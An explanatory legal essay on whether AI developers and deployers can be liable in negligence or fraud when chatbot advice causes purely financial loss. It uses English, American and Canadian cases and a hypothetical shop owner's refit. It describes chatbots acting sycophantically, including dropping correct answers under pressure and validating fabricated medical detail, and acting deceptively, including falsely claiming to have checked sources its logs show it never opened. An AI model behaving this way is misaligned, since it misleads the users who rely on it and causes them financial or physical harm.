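# Liability for AI advice that causes only financial loss

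## What purely financial loss is and how AI advice causes it

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant (the person suing) or damage to the claimant's property. An investor who loses money by following a bad share tip suffers it, and so does a café owner who loses a day's takings because a burst water main has closed the street. Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, covers injury and property damage far more readily than pure economic loss. In England, the United States and many other countries, courts start from the position that whoever suffers a pure economic loss has to bear it.

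The rule is much older than computing. It matters for chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT because people ask them about taxes, leases, benefits and investments, and a bad answer can cost money without injuring anyone or damaging property. Courts make an exception for careless statements that someone reasonably relies on, and most negligence claims over AI advice would have to fit within it.

Whether a financial loss counts as pure depends on how it came about. In *Armstead v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Company Ltd* (2024), Lorna Armstead was driving a hired Mini when a careless van driver hit it. Her hire agreement required her to pay the hire company £1,560 for the days the car was off the road. Three lower courts refused to make the van driver's insurer cover that sum, but the UK Supreme Court awarded it because the debt followed from damage to a car in her possession. If the van driver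 had instead carelessly blocked her in, and she had owed the same £1,560 for returning the car late, the debt would have been pure economic loss because the car was undamaged. A claimant normally cannot recover such a loss in negligence.

### The Spartan Steel case

English lawyers usually learn the rule from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Spartan Steel and Alloys Ltd. v Martin & Co (Contractors) Ltd* (decided in 1972, reported in 1973). Contractors were digging up a road about a quarter of a mile from a stainless steel factory in Birmingham. They had plans showing where the cables ran, but their men carelessly cut the factory's power cable with a mechanical shovel. The electricity board shut off the power for 14 hours while it repaired the cable.

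The factory worked around the clock, and its furnace was full of metal when the power failed. To stop the metal from solidifying and damaging the furnace, the staff melted it with oxygen and poured it out, which left it worth much less. With power, they could have completed four more melts over the rest of the night. The contractors admitted negligence, so the only dispute was how much they owed.

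| Loss | Sum | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in value of the metal in the furnace | £368 | Yes: damage to the factory's property |
| Profit on that melt | £400 | Yes: it followed from the damage |
| Profit on four later melts | £1,767 | No: pure economic loss |

The trial judge awarded all £2,535, but the Court of Appeal cut this to £768. One careless act caused all three losses, and anyone could have foreseen them. But the factory owned only the metal and not the cable, so it lost the later melts through damage to somebody else's property. Its barrister tried to attach the £1,767 lost on the later melts to the valid claim for the spoiled metal, as what some textbooks called "parasitic" damages. Lord Denning, the senior judge, rejected this argument. Suffering some physical damage does not entitle a claimant to recover every other loss from the same event.

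Denning thought the question was ultimately one of policy, and he gave five reasons for his answer. The electricity board was not itself liable to customers for economic loss from a power cut, so it would be odd to make a contractor liable. Power cuts are a hazard that most people put up with, insure against or make up for by working harder the next day. Claims would be endless and hard to check, since a factory could blame the blackout for a machine that would have stood idle anyway. A community can bear many small losses more easily than one contractor can bear the total. People with physical damage, whom he regarded as the deserving cases, already had a remedy.

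Lord Justice Edmund Davies disagreed. He thought a direct and foreseeable loss deserved compensation whether or not anything had been damaged. He accepted that this could be disastrous for a careless defendant, but pointed out that courts allow claims for physical damage that can be just as ruinous. The third judge, Lord Justice Lawton, sided with Denning.

Denning's reasons apply only partly to a chatbot's bad advice. His point about electricity boards has no obvious counterpart, but his worry about the number of claims does. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million users a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare alone, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), and one flaw in a model can spoil a great many answers. Claims would be easier to check in one respect, because a chat log preserves what the chatbot told the user, though it cannot establish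 what the user would have done with a better answer.

### Contract, tort and the possible defendants

Someone who loses money through bad advice can sue in contract or in tort. Contract law enforces what the parties agreed, and since most contracts are about money, the rule in Spartan Steel does not bar contract claims. Tort law deals with wrongs between people whether or not they have agreed anything. The most important tort for careless advice is negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or class of people), failed to take that care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Judges have not always agreed on which of these requirements a claim for pure economic loss fails to meet. Denning noted that some courts said there was no duty and others that the loss was too remote,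 and he found the cases hard to classify.

The fullest recent account of how English law would handle AI is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored expert group. It deals with people who did not intend to cause harm. In the draft it published for comment, the Taskforce expected economic harm to arise mainly when a professional uses AI in work for a client or when a chatbot gives false information or advice, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026).

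A claimant cannot sue the AI system because it has no legal personality in English law. For the same reason, nobody is liable for what it does in the way an employer is liable for an employee's actions. The claimant has to sue a person or company, and there are three possible defendants.

The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI. The final statement, summarised in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), treats developers of general-purpose models as less exposed to liability when harm comes from uses they could not foresee or that someone further down the chain failed to test. This should help developers that sell their models to other businesses more than those whose own chatbots answer the public directly, since in the second case there may be nobody further down the chain to blame.

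A deployer is a business that provides an AI system to its customers or uses one in its own work. A bank with a chatbot on its website is a deployer. The Taskforce thinks that companies that develop task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care, and some deployers build such applications themselves.

An accountant, lawyer or surveyor who uses AI for a client is also a deployer, but the client would bring the usual kind of claim against a professional adviser. The client could argue that the adviser chose an unsuitable tool or failed to check its output. The Taskforce says a professional could also be liable for not using AI where a competent colleague would have.

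Almost none of this has come before a judge. The Law Gazette quotes the Taskforce's finding that negligence "does not appear to have been so applied to date" to AI failures. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Gazette that in practice there is always a user who decided to deploy the AI, and that this decision usually causes the harm. His reasoning fits a hospital or law firm that deploys AI. But when a member of the public asks a chatbot for advice, the user is also the victim and can sue only the developer or a deployer.

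### Wrong, sycophantic and deceptive answers

Bad advice from a chatbot can be wrong, sycophantic or deceptive, and "honesty failure" is an umbrella term for all of these.

A wrong answer states something false, as when a chatbot gives a tax deadline as 31 March instead of 31 January. A false statement that the model has invented and presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. SCL mentions lawyers who submitted AI-invented court decisions to judges.

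Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answer less accurate. For example, a chatbot might call a user's business plan brilliant even though the plan includes no customers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the update had made ChatGPT overly agreeable and flattering, according to Reuters.

For liability purposes, deception is output that creates a false belief contradicted by the model's own reasoning or records. For example, a model asked to compare three insurance policies might report that it read all three when its activity log shows that it opened only one. The user cannot distinguish this from an honest mistake by reading the answer. Doing so requires the log or the model's written reasoning, which the company usually has and the user does not.

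### The shop owner's refit

An invented case makes it easier to compare legal systems. A shop owner wants to refit her premises for £30,000 and asks a chatbot whether a public grant will cover the cost. The chatbot says probably not. She insists that it must because the refit will improve the business, and the chatbot then agrees that it will. She has the work done and pays the builder. The grant body then refuses her application.

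She would not have ordered the refit without the grant. It has some value to her, because the shop is pleasanter and sells a little more, but she puts that value at only £18,000. Her loss is what she paid less what she got:

£30,000 − £18,000 = £12,000.

Tort damages aim to put the claimant where she would have been without the wrong, which here means no refit and £30,000 still in the bank. If somebody had promised her the grant in a binding contract, she could have claimed the full £30,000, because the promise, if kept, would have given her the refit for free. The chatbot promised no grant, so the relevant sum is £12,000.

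All of it is pure economic loss, because the builder did good work, nobody was hurt and nothing in the shop broke. If the chatbot had instead told her that a wall was safe to remove, and the ceiling had fallen on her stock, her claim would have been for property damage and the rule would not have barred it.

The honesty failure in this basic version is sycophancy, because the model changed its correct first answer under pressure, without any new information. Her part in getting the second answer will also count against her when a court considers whether she was reasonable to rely on it.

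The case has four variants, which differ in who supplied the answer and who lost the money:

- A: She used a free general chatbot that its developer offers to the public.
- B: She used the same chatbot on a paid subscription, so she has a contract with the developer and has given it money.
- C: She used a chatbot on the grant body's own website. The grant body is the deployer, and it is also the organisation one would expect to know the rules.
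- D: She forwarded the free chatbot's answer to an investor, who paid for the refit because of it and bears the £12,000 loss. The investor never used the chatbot, and the developer had no idea that the investor existed.

Any of them could also involve hallucination or deception. The model would be hallucinating if it invented a rule, such as a clause under which the grant pays for shop refits. It would be deceiving her if it said it had checked the grant body's official page when, according to its records, it had never opened the page. The £12,000 would stay the same in each case, but the legal position may change.

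### When the same behaviour injures someone

A lawsuit from July 2026 shows how much the kind of harm matters. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who also worked in real estate, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court. The complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), alleges that GPT-4o diagnosed him with a disorder, drew up a recovery plan and advised him to stay in his recliner and move little, despite recurring dizzy spells. It also alleges that when he mentioned tenderness in his groin, GPT-4o told him this was very likely minor. On 13 July 2025 he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, with blood clots in both lungs. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused it.

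The alleged behaviour is similar to what the shop owner experienced. Winters lists sycophancy among the model's design defects and says the model "validated, reinforced, and elaborated on" inaccurate or fabricated medical detail. He also says its early answers included advice to consult a healthcare provider, which became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

He is suing in negligence and in strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, over the product's design and lack of warnings. He adds a negligence claim based on California's ban on practising medicine without a licence. Some of the losses he claims are financial: his career, the ministry he had built up, and his home. But he ties these losses to a bodily injury, so the rule against recovering pure economic loss does not bar them, just as it did not bar the £400 of lost profit on the spoiled melt in Birmingham.

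Winters still has to prove the rest of his case. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Reuters that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. A court may agree with Pusateri about causation. But if the same model had talked Winters into a hopeless investment, and he had lost his home but not his health, he would have had to show that the financial-loss rule didn't bar his negligence claim before a court would consider causation.

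The shop owner's £12,000 loss raises two questions. The first is who could legally recover the money, and from whom, in each variant and in different countries. The second is whether, if nobody can recover it, AI companies have less reason to make their systems honest about things that cost people only money.

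## How common law courts treat careless statements that cost money

The rule against recovering pure economic loss, known as the exclusionary rule, is an obstacle to the shop owner's claim for £12,000. In common law countries, where judges have built much of the law case by case, she can try to overcome it by suing for negligent misstatement, which means carelessly giving false information or advice, so that someone who relies on it loses money. American courts call this negligent misrepresentation.

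### Fear of unlimited liability

The best-known defence of the rule comes from Benjamin Cardozo, chief judge of New York's highest court, in *Ultramares Corporation v Touche* (1931). The accountants Touche, Niven & Co had certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co, a rubber importer, was worth more than $1 million. Stern was actually insolvent, and somebody had added invented debts owed by customers to its books. Touche supplied 32 certified copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. Ultramares lent Stern money after seeing one, and Stern went bankrupt.

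A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for negligence, but Cardozo's court overturned the award. Cardozo wrote that if carelessness were enough, one overlooked forgery might expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A careless driver can injure only the people within reach of the car, but a false balance sheet can mislead anyone who gets a copy, for as long as copies circulate, and the loss can be as large as the amount they lend.

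Another reason, according to the American Law Institute, is that people who can foresee a financial risk can often deal with it by contract, and that judges should be slow to disturb their bargain. The Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers that writes influential summaries of US case law called Restatements.

Neither reason fits a chatbot perfectly. The class of possible claimants is less indeterminate when the person suing is the one who typed the question, because the developer can count its users and usually has a record of the conversation. The amount of liability is harder to limit, since a developer charges the same for an answer about a £30,000 refit as for one about a £30 million takeover, and often charges nothing. As for contract, a shop owner using a free chatbot cannot negotiate terms with OpenAI.

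### The exception for statements

English law acquired its exception in *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1963. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was booking advertisements for a client, Easipower, on terms that made the agency liable if Easipower did not pay. Through its own bank, it asked Easipower's bank, Heller, whether the client was financially sound. Heller replied that Easipower was good for its ordinary business engagements, but marked the letter "without responsibility". Easipower went into liquidation, and Hedley Byrne lost about £17,000.

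The bank, Heller, had charged nothing and had no contract with the agency, Hedley Byrne. All five judges nevertheless thought that a bank in its position could owe a duty of care. Lord Reid reasoned that someone who knows another person is trusting his skill and judgement can keep quiet, or can answer while making clear that he accepts no responsibility. If he simply answers, he accepts some responsibility for answering carefully. The case established this principle, but Hedley Byrne lost because Heller had made clear that it accepted no responsibility.

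Later courts made assumption of responsibility the usual English test. They judge it objectively, by what the defendant said and did, so a company cannot avoid liability by proving that it privately never meant to be responsible. A disclaimer can prevent liability, as the one in Heller's letter did. A line under the chat box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes is not quite the same, since it warns about the quality of the answers but leaves open who bears the loss from a bad one. A developer's terms of use may go further, although statutes limit the effect of some disclaimers.

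*Caparo Industries plc v Dickman* (1990) narrowed the exception. Caparo owned shares in an electrical goods company, Fidelity, and took it over after reading accounts that showed a profit of about £1.3 million. Caparo said there had really been a loss of more than £400,000, and sued the auditors. The House of Lords assumed that this was true and still found no duty. Auditors report to shareholders so that the shareholders can supervise the directors, and Caparo had used the report to decide whether to buy a company. Lord Oliver drew from the earlier cases a set of conditions that usually have to be met:

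- The adviser knows, or can infer, the purpose for which someone wants the advice.
- The adviser knows that the advice will reach the claimant, either by name or as one of an identifiable group, for that purpose.
- The adviser knows that the claimant is likely to act on it without making independent enquiries.
- The claimant does act on it, and loses by doing so.

Even a sympathetic claimant can fail the second condition. In *Playboy Club London Ltd v Banca Nazionale del Lavoro* (2018), a London casino wanted a bank reference for a gambler. To protect his privacy, the casino had an associated company request one without mentioning the casino or gambling. The bank carelessly vouched for him, his cheques bounced, and the casino lost about £800,000. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank owed a duty only to the company that had asked.

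### Reliance and free advice

The same court dealt with the third condition in *Steel v NRAM Ltd* (2018). Jane Steel, a Scottish solicitor, acted for a borrower that was selling one of its units in a business park. The lender had agreed to release that unit from its security in return for repayment of part of the debt. Steel wrongly told the lender by email that the whole loan was being repaid, and asked it to sign documents releasing all of its security. The lender signed without checking its own file, and lost about £370,000 when the borrower later became insolvent.

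Steel had been careless, but the Supreme Court held that she owed the lender no duty. Lord Wilson found that the lender could not reasonably rely on her statement without checking it, and that she could not have been expected to foresee that it would. The lender knew the terms of its own loan, could have looked them up in minutes, and was dealing with the other side's lawyer. A claimant's failure to check can therefore mean that no duty existed, rather than only reducing the damages.

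Users of free chatbots have a better precedent in *Burgess v Lejonvarn* (2017). Basia Lejonvarn, an architect, helped her friends Peter and Lynn Burgess landscape their garden. She charged nothing for the early work, which included finding a contractor and managing the project. The Burgesses fell out with her over the cost and quality of the work and claimed about £265,000. The Court of Appeal agreed that there was no contract, but held that Lejonvarn owed a duty of care in the professional services she had actually provided. It gave weight to the size and length of the project, which made her help quite different from a casual opinion at a party.

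So free advice can carry a duty, but the Burgesses still lost, because the judge at the 2018 trial found that Lejonvarn had not been negligent. The analogy with a chatbot is also incomplete, because Lejonvarn knew her friends, their garden and roughly what they meant to spend. A single answer from a chatbot about a grant looks more like the opinion at the party, while weeks of conversation about one project look more like her work for the Burgesses.

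### The American and Canadian rules

Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977) is the usual American starting point. It covers a person who, in the course of business or in a transaction in which he has a financial interest, carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions. The developer of a free chatbot could meet the business or financial interest requirement, since it hopes to profit from the chatbot somehow. The claimant must have justifiably relied on the information and lost money in the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind. She must also belong to the limited group that the supplier meant to guide, or knew the recipient meant to guide.

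The supplier need not know her name, so section 552 is broader than *Ultramares*, although New York's courts still require some conduct linking the accountant to the particular lender. Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) on liability for economic harm (2020) keeps most of section 552 but excludes misstatements that one party to a contract makes to the other while negotiating or performing it. In variant B, a paying subscriber in a state that follows section 5 would therefore probably have to sue on her contract, whereas in England duties in contract and tort can coexist.

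Canada's leading case is *Deloitte & Touche v Livent Inc* (2017). Livent was a Toronto theatre company whose founders had falsified its accounts. Deloitte discovered irregularities in 1997 but stayed on, helped the company with a press release and a letter meant to attract investors, and later approved its annual accounts. After the collapse, Livent's receiver sued, arguing that with accurate accounts the business would have stopped sooner and lost less. The trial judge awarded about C$84.75 million.

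The Supreme Court of Canada cut the damages Deloitte owed Livent to C$40.4 million by four votes to three. The majority asked what Deloitte had undertaken to do, and for what purpose. Deloitte had helped with the press release and the letter so that Livent could raise money, and this was not an undertaking to protect Livent from its own managers. But one purpose of the annual audit was to let shareholders oversee management, so the majority upheld damages for the audit. The three dissenting judges would have awarded nothing. Applying *Livent* to a chatbot means asking what its developer undertook to help with. A promise to help with "almost anything" is too broad for a court to enforce, but it is also awkward for a company that makes that promise in its advertising.

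### The UK Taskforce's view of chatbots

None of these cases involved a machine that composes its own answers, but the legal statement by Lavy and colleagues applies the principles from the cases to such a machine. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026. It is not binding, but English judges will probably read it. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

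The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its output is hard to predict from the input, its reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control. This creates a difficulty in a claim for misstatement, because the claimant has to show that some person or company made the statement through the chatbot or adopted it afterwards. That difficulty did not arise in Hedley Byrne, where a person at Heller wrote the letter. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the Taskforce found that no English authority settles whether an AI can make a statement on somebody's behalf.

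A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the Taskforce's view that a court would probably not regard the developer of a model or application as "making a statement" to users. The court would look instead at the business using the chatbot, for example in customer service. If that business presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority, the court is likely to treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own. A Canadian tribunal has already held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake about fares. If the provider labels the output as AI-generated and unreviewed, a court is less likely to attribute it to the provider, but the provider might still be making an implied claim about how well it had developed and tested the tool.

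That last point also lets the shop owner argue that she relied on the developer's own statement, "this is a well-tested assistant". She would need to show that the statement was false and that the developer made it carelessly. This argument avoids the question of who makes a chatbot's statements, but general praise of a product is very different from Heller's letter about one named company.

The next problem is whether the developer owes a duty of care. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* gives the fullest account, based on the draft of January 2026. Under that draft, a developer generally owes a duty only if it knows that somebody is likely to act on the information for a known purpose. This applies *Caparo* to software, and it explains why the developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed than the maker of a bespoke tool. OpenAI knows only that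 people will ask ChatGPT about all kinds of subjects, while a company that builds a chatbot to tell small businesses which grants they can get knows who will ask, what they will ask about and how they will use the answer.

According to the draft, the developer could be liable to a group, such as visitors to a website, without knowing each user or what the chatbot told them. The shop owner can also argue that the developer knew her purpose, because she told the chatbot about the refit, the £30,000 and the grant. But nobody at the developer read the conversation, and no English court has decided whether a company knows what users type into its model. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about trading programs that had made contracts without human involvement, weakens her argument. The court there looked at what the programmer knew, and a programmer at OpenAI would know nothing about her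 shop.

The draft lists several factors that bear on reliance: how the company marketed the tool, whether it targeted consumers or professionals, whether it disclosed that users were dealing with AI, and what society now expects of language models. Judges would also look at the user's prompts, which affect the answer and may show what she understood. Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that "even with the best prompts, the information provided may be inaccurate".

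A claimant who establishes a duty must still prove carelessness. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that the Taskforce would look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the system. A false answer is not enough by itself. The same is true of human advisers, who do not guarantee that they are right. But a user knows much less about a developer's testing than a client does about an accountant's work.

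The Taskforce also considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless such acts were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* makes this its headline. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) correctly treats the remark as one about causation. A developer cannot argue that the AI's autonomy broke the causal link between its own carelessness and the loss. The remark does not help the shop owner establish a duty of care where *Caparo* would deny one.

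The Taskforce concludes overall that existing law is enough. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes it as finding "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI failures and, in many cases, no practical difficulty either. This is persuasive as a claim about legal concepts, since each problem so far has had a recognisable precedent. But existing law can be enough to decide a case and still leave the victim with nothing. Lavy told the Law Gazette that his team had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be.

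### The four variants

If the chatbot gave the shop owner a wrong answer without her pressing it, English law would probably treat the variants as follows.

| Variant | Company's own statement? | Duty to the person who lost money? | Reasonable to rely without checking? | Where the claim probably fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: free general chatbot | Doubtful | Doubtful: no specific purpose known | Doubtful: she could have asked the grant body | Duty |
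| B: paid general chatbot | Doubtful | Stronger, subject to the contract | Somewhat more reasonable | Duty, or the contract's terms |
| C: grant body's own chatbot | Probably | Probably | Probably | Breach, if anywhere |
| D: answer forwarded to an investor | Doubtful | Almost certainly not | Doubtful | Duty |

Whether a duty exists in Variant A is a more open question than the Taskforce's general view suggests, because no other business stands between the developer and the user. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, thinks the leading Supreme Court cases point towards a duty. He suggests that a company that markets an "intelligent assistant" could have taken on responsibility for providing information of the standard expected of a human secretary.

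Wong does not think a general disclaimer should eliminate the duty, at least where a human adviser gives detailed advice for a fee. He also would not let a user create a duty by manipulating the chatbot into posing as a lawyer. In cases between these two, he expects courts to consider everything the provider and its chatbot have represented. His reading of the law is reasonable, but a court following *Caparo* could accept it and still find that the developer did not know enough about this transaction to owe a duty. The claim in Variant A probably fails, though less certainly than the claim in Variant D.

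*Hedley Byrne* and *Lejonvarn* show that a duty of care can exist without payment, so the user's subscription in variant B adds only some evidence that the developer took the work seriously and that she was entitled to do so too. Its main effect is to create a contract, whose terms could add to the protection she has under negligence law or remove it.

In variant C, the grant body put the chatbot on its website for people like her and would expect them to use its answer to decide whether to spend money. All of Lord Oliver's conditions appear to be met. She would still have to show that the grant body had been careless, for example by never testing the chatbot on questions about shop refits. If it had chosen a suitable product, tested it well and corrected errors promptly, she could lose even though the answer was wrong.

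The investor in variant D is in a worse position than the Playboy casino, which had arranged for somebody to ask the question on its behalf. Section 552 would not help the investor unless the developer knew that the shop owner meant to pass the answer on. A claim against the shop owner is also unpromising. Slaughter and May report the Taskforce's view that someone who merely passes on information as AI output, without any knowledge or belief about it, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy. She would be more likely to be liable if she had removed the chatbot's name and presented the answer as her own research.

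### When the user pressed for the answer

In the basic version of the case, the chatbot changed its first answer, which was correct, because the shop owner insisted. The change might affect three issues in her claim: whether she reasonably relied on the chatbot, how much of the loss is her own fault, and whether the developer was careless.

*Steel* is the obvious authority against her on reliance. She had the right answer in front of her, gave the chatbot no new facts, and could have phoned the grant body before spending £30,000. Her prompts would prove all of this. A court might well conclude that she had already decided and only wanted the chatbot's approval.

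On the other side, an accountant who gives correct advice and then gives in when the client disputes it is still responsible. Part of an adviser's job is to withstand a client who wants a different answer. The lender in *Steel* also knew its own loan better than Steel did, while the shop owner asked because she did not know the grant rules. If the chatbot tells her she is right and gives a reason, she cannot easily tell whether it is flattering her or accepting a valid correction, since people often do correct chatbots successfully.

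What she typed would therefore matter a lot. "Are you sure? It will improve the business" only prompts the chatbot to reassess its answer. If she typed "The grant office has confirmed that refits qualify" when it had not, she could hardly complain about an answer based on that false premise. If she typed "Just agree with me", she would have nothing to rely on. In the basic case, she argued without lying. She would probably lose on reliance against the developer of a free chatbot, but she would have a fair chance against the grant body, because a customer who argues with an official and wins normally assumes that the official knows the rules.

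Public knowledge of sycophancy both weakens and strengthens the claim. The draft statement treats society's changing expectations as relevant to reliance, so as more people learn that chatbots flatter users, it becomes less reasonable to trust one that has just changed its answer. That knowledge also makes it harder for a developer to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem.

If a shop owner's reliance was reasonable enough to create a duty, her own carelessness could still reduce the damages through contributory negligence. Pinsent Masons quote the Taskforce's statement that this is "never a complete defence", and its examples include a user who ignores warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. According to Mishcon de Reya, the final version adds a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing of serious hazards that another route would avoid. Enyo Law report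 that a non-commercial user is less likely to share the blame than a commercial one, which would count against the shop owner.

English judges have gone both ways on this in cases about human advisers. In *Gran Gelato Ltd v Richcliff (Group) Ltd* (1992), a tenant had relied on a landlord's careless answer about a lease without making enquiries of its own. The judge accepted that he could reduce the damages but refused to, because the tenant had done exactly what the landlord intended. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), by contrast, the Supreme Court left in place a 50% reduction for a lender that had followed its auditors' bad accounting advice but had managed its own financial risks badly. The same reduction would leave the shop owner with:

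£12,000 × (1 − 0.5) = £6,000.

In the United States, section 552A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts bars the whole claim if the claimant was negligent in relying on a careless statement, although many states now reduce damages instead.

A developer's carelessness may be easier to prove when its AI is sycophantic than when it produces an isolated hallucination. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports the Taskforce's view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it genuinely difficult to predict how the system failed. A developer might argue this about one invented grant rule, but could not easily do so about a general tendency to give in to users, particularly after OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for being too agreeable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses the argument that such failures are foreseeable as a class even when nobody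 could have predicted the particular one. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty, but thinks it leaves open how to divide the fault between user and developer.

A developer can measure how often a model abandons correct answers by asking it questions with known answers and objecting when it gets them right. A high rate would not by itself prove negligence, because a model that never backed down would also reject users' valid corrections, and no court or regulator has said what rate is too high. Evidence that the developer had a safer version available, or skipped a test that its competitors ran, would help the claimant more.

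She would then have to prove that the carelessness made a difference. The Taskforce suggests that experiments comparing different inputs or safeguards could help. Suppose an expert puts her conversation to the released model 1,000 times, and it gives in 600 times. A carefully trained version gives in 100 times. The chance that the careful version would have held firm is:

1 − 100/1,000 = 0.90.

That is well over the threshold of 50% she has to pass, because civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities. But if the careful version gives in 550 times, the chance falls to 45% and her claim fails, even though the released model was worse. The more often carefully made models are sycophantic, the harder it is for any one user to show that carelessness caused her loss.

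Courts have relaxed the requirement to prove causation for some asbestos victims, who need to show only that a defendant materially increased their risk of disease. A&O Shearman point out that nobody has yet applied this exception outside personal injury. A claimant might benefit more if the developer failed to keep logs it should have kept, because a judge may then treat her evidence generously and the developer's critically.

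The Taskforce suggests that an application developer who issues updates to deal with known risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A developer who fixes sycophancy might therefore take on responsibility for it. A&O Shearman acknowledge this perverse incentive against fixing faults, but think leaving a known fault alone is riskier because it makes losses more likely and looks worse if a court finds a duty anyway.

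### Whether anyone would sue

Wong thinks chatbot providers probably owe a duty, but he doubts individuals will get the chance to prove it. He finds it hard to see why someone misinformed by ChatGPT would think it worthwhile to sue OpenAI without organised strategic litigation. The shop owner's case supports his view. Her £12,000 claim is above the usual £10,000 limit for England's small claims procedure, in which each side generally pays its own lawyers. Above that limit, the loser normally pays a large part of the winner's costs. She would risk having to pay those costs, and would have to pay an expert to test the model, for a sum that might be reduced to £6,000 if she were found partly to blame.

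Users could share the cost of suing by joining their claims, but misstatement claims are difficult to combine because each person has to show what advice the chatbot gave her, why she believed it and what she would otherwise have done. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped a single claimant from seeking damages on behalf of about four million iPhone users without proof of what each had suffered.

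The Taskforce's optimism does not really answer this objection, because it concerns what a judge could do once a case reaches court. CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) reports that Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, welcomed the project but said it needs to be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the gap over causation is more theoretical than real, because courts have found ways to decide difficult cases before. The asbestos cases he had in mind involved fatal illness and large sums.

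Wong expects litigation to become more likely if businesses replace employees with chatbots, because more would be at stake. Those businesses would have contracts with their suppliers, and any duty in negligence would exist alongside those contracts. The first English judgment on a chatbot's careless advice may therefore come from a dispute between two companies that centres on a negotiated contract, and it may not settle the position of a shop owner with a free account.

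## Whether an AI company can be liable in fraud for a model's deception

Most obstacles to the shop owner's negligence claim disappear if she can prove fraud, which English lawyers call deceit. Fraud victims routinely recover pure economic loss. They do not have to show an assumption of responsibility or any other special relationship, because everybody has a duty not to lie to people to make them act. In *Ultramares*, Cardozo's court rejected the lender's negligence claim but ordered a new trial of its fraud claim. The accountants had certified, as if from their own knowledge, that the balance sheet matched the company's books, and a jury might have found that they had no such knowledge.

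Proving fraud could also double her damages. The House of Lords held in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping Corporation* (2002) that a fraudster cannot reduce the damages by blaming the victim's carelessness, so she would get the full £12,000, where a negligence claim might bring only £6,000. CMS's *LLM let you down* explains that a contract cannot exclude liability for fraud, so the developer's terms of use would not protect it either.

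In return, she has to prove more about the company. It must have made a false statement and meant her, or a group that included her, to act on it, and somebody at the company must have known the statement was false or not cared whether it was true. She must also have acted on the statement and lost money. The investor in variant D would probably fail because the company never meant outsiders to act on forwarded answers. The shop owner's main difficulty would be proving the company's state of mind.

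### What the speaker has to know

The leading case is *Derry v Peek* (1889). An Act of Parliament let a Plymouth tramway company use horses, or steam if the Board of Trade consented. In 1883 the company's directors issued a prospectus saying that it had the right to use steam, without mentioning the need for consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused consent for most of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors.

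The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their statement. The House of Lords disagreed. Lord Herschell explained that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". Recklessness in this sense means indifference to the truth, and even serious carelessness is not enough. The directors had wrongly thought the Board's consent was a formality, so they believed what they said. If they had not believed it, they would have been liable even without any wish to cheat Peek.

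Herschell added two qualifications that matter for AI companies. If a belief has no reasonable basis, a court may infer that the speaker never held it. And a speaker who suspected the truth and "purposely abstained from inquiring" is as fraudulent as one who lied.

### Why the model's apparent knowledge does not count

In the deceptive version of the shop owner's case, the chatbot says it has checked the grant body's official page, but its log shows that it has not. A human clerk who said this would be committing a simple fraud, because he would know he had not looked. But a model is not a legal person, so its apparent knowledge does not legally count as anyone's knowledge.

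*Involving LLMs in legal processes is risky* (2023) discusses the suggestion that ChatGPT "recklessly lies", because it has no mechanism for judging whether its output is true. The phrase sounds like Herschell's third kind of fraud. The description is now out of date, since many chatbots can look things up. It would not have helped a claimant in 2023 either, because the recklessness has to be a person's. Delaware officials announced a plan in July 2026 to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal (2026). That might create a new kind of defendant, but a court would still have to decide what such a firm knows.

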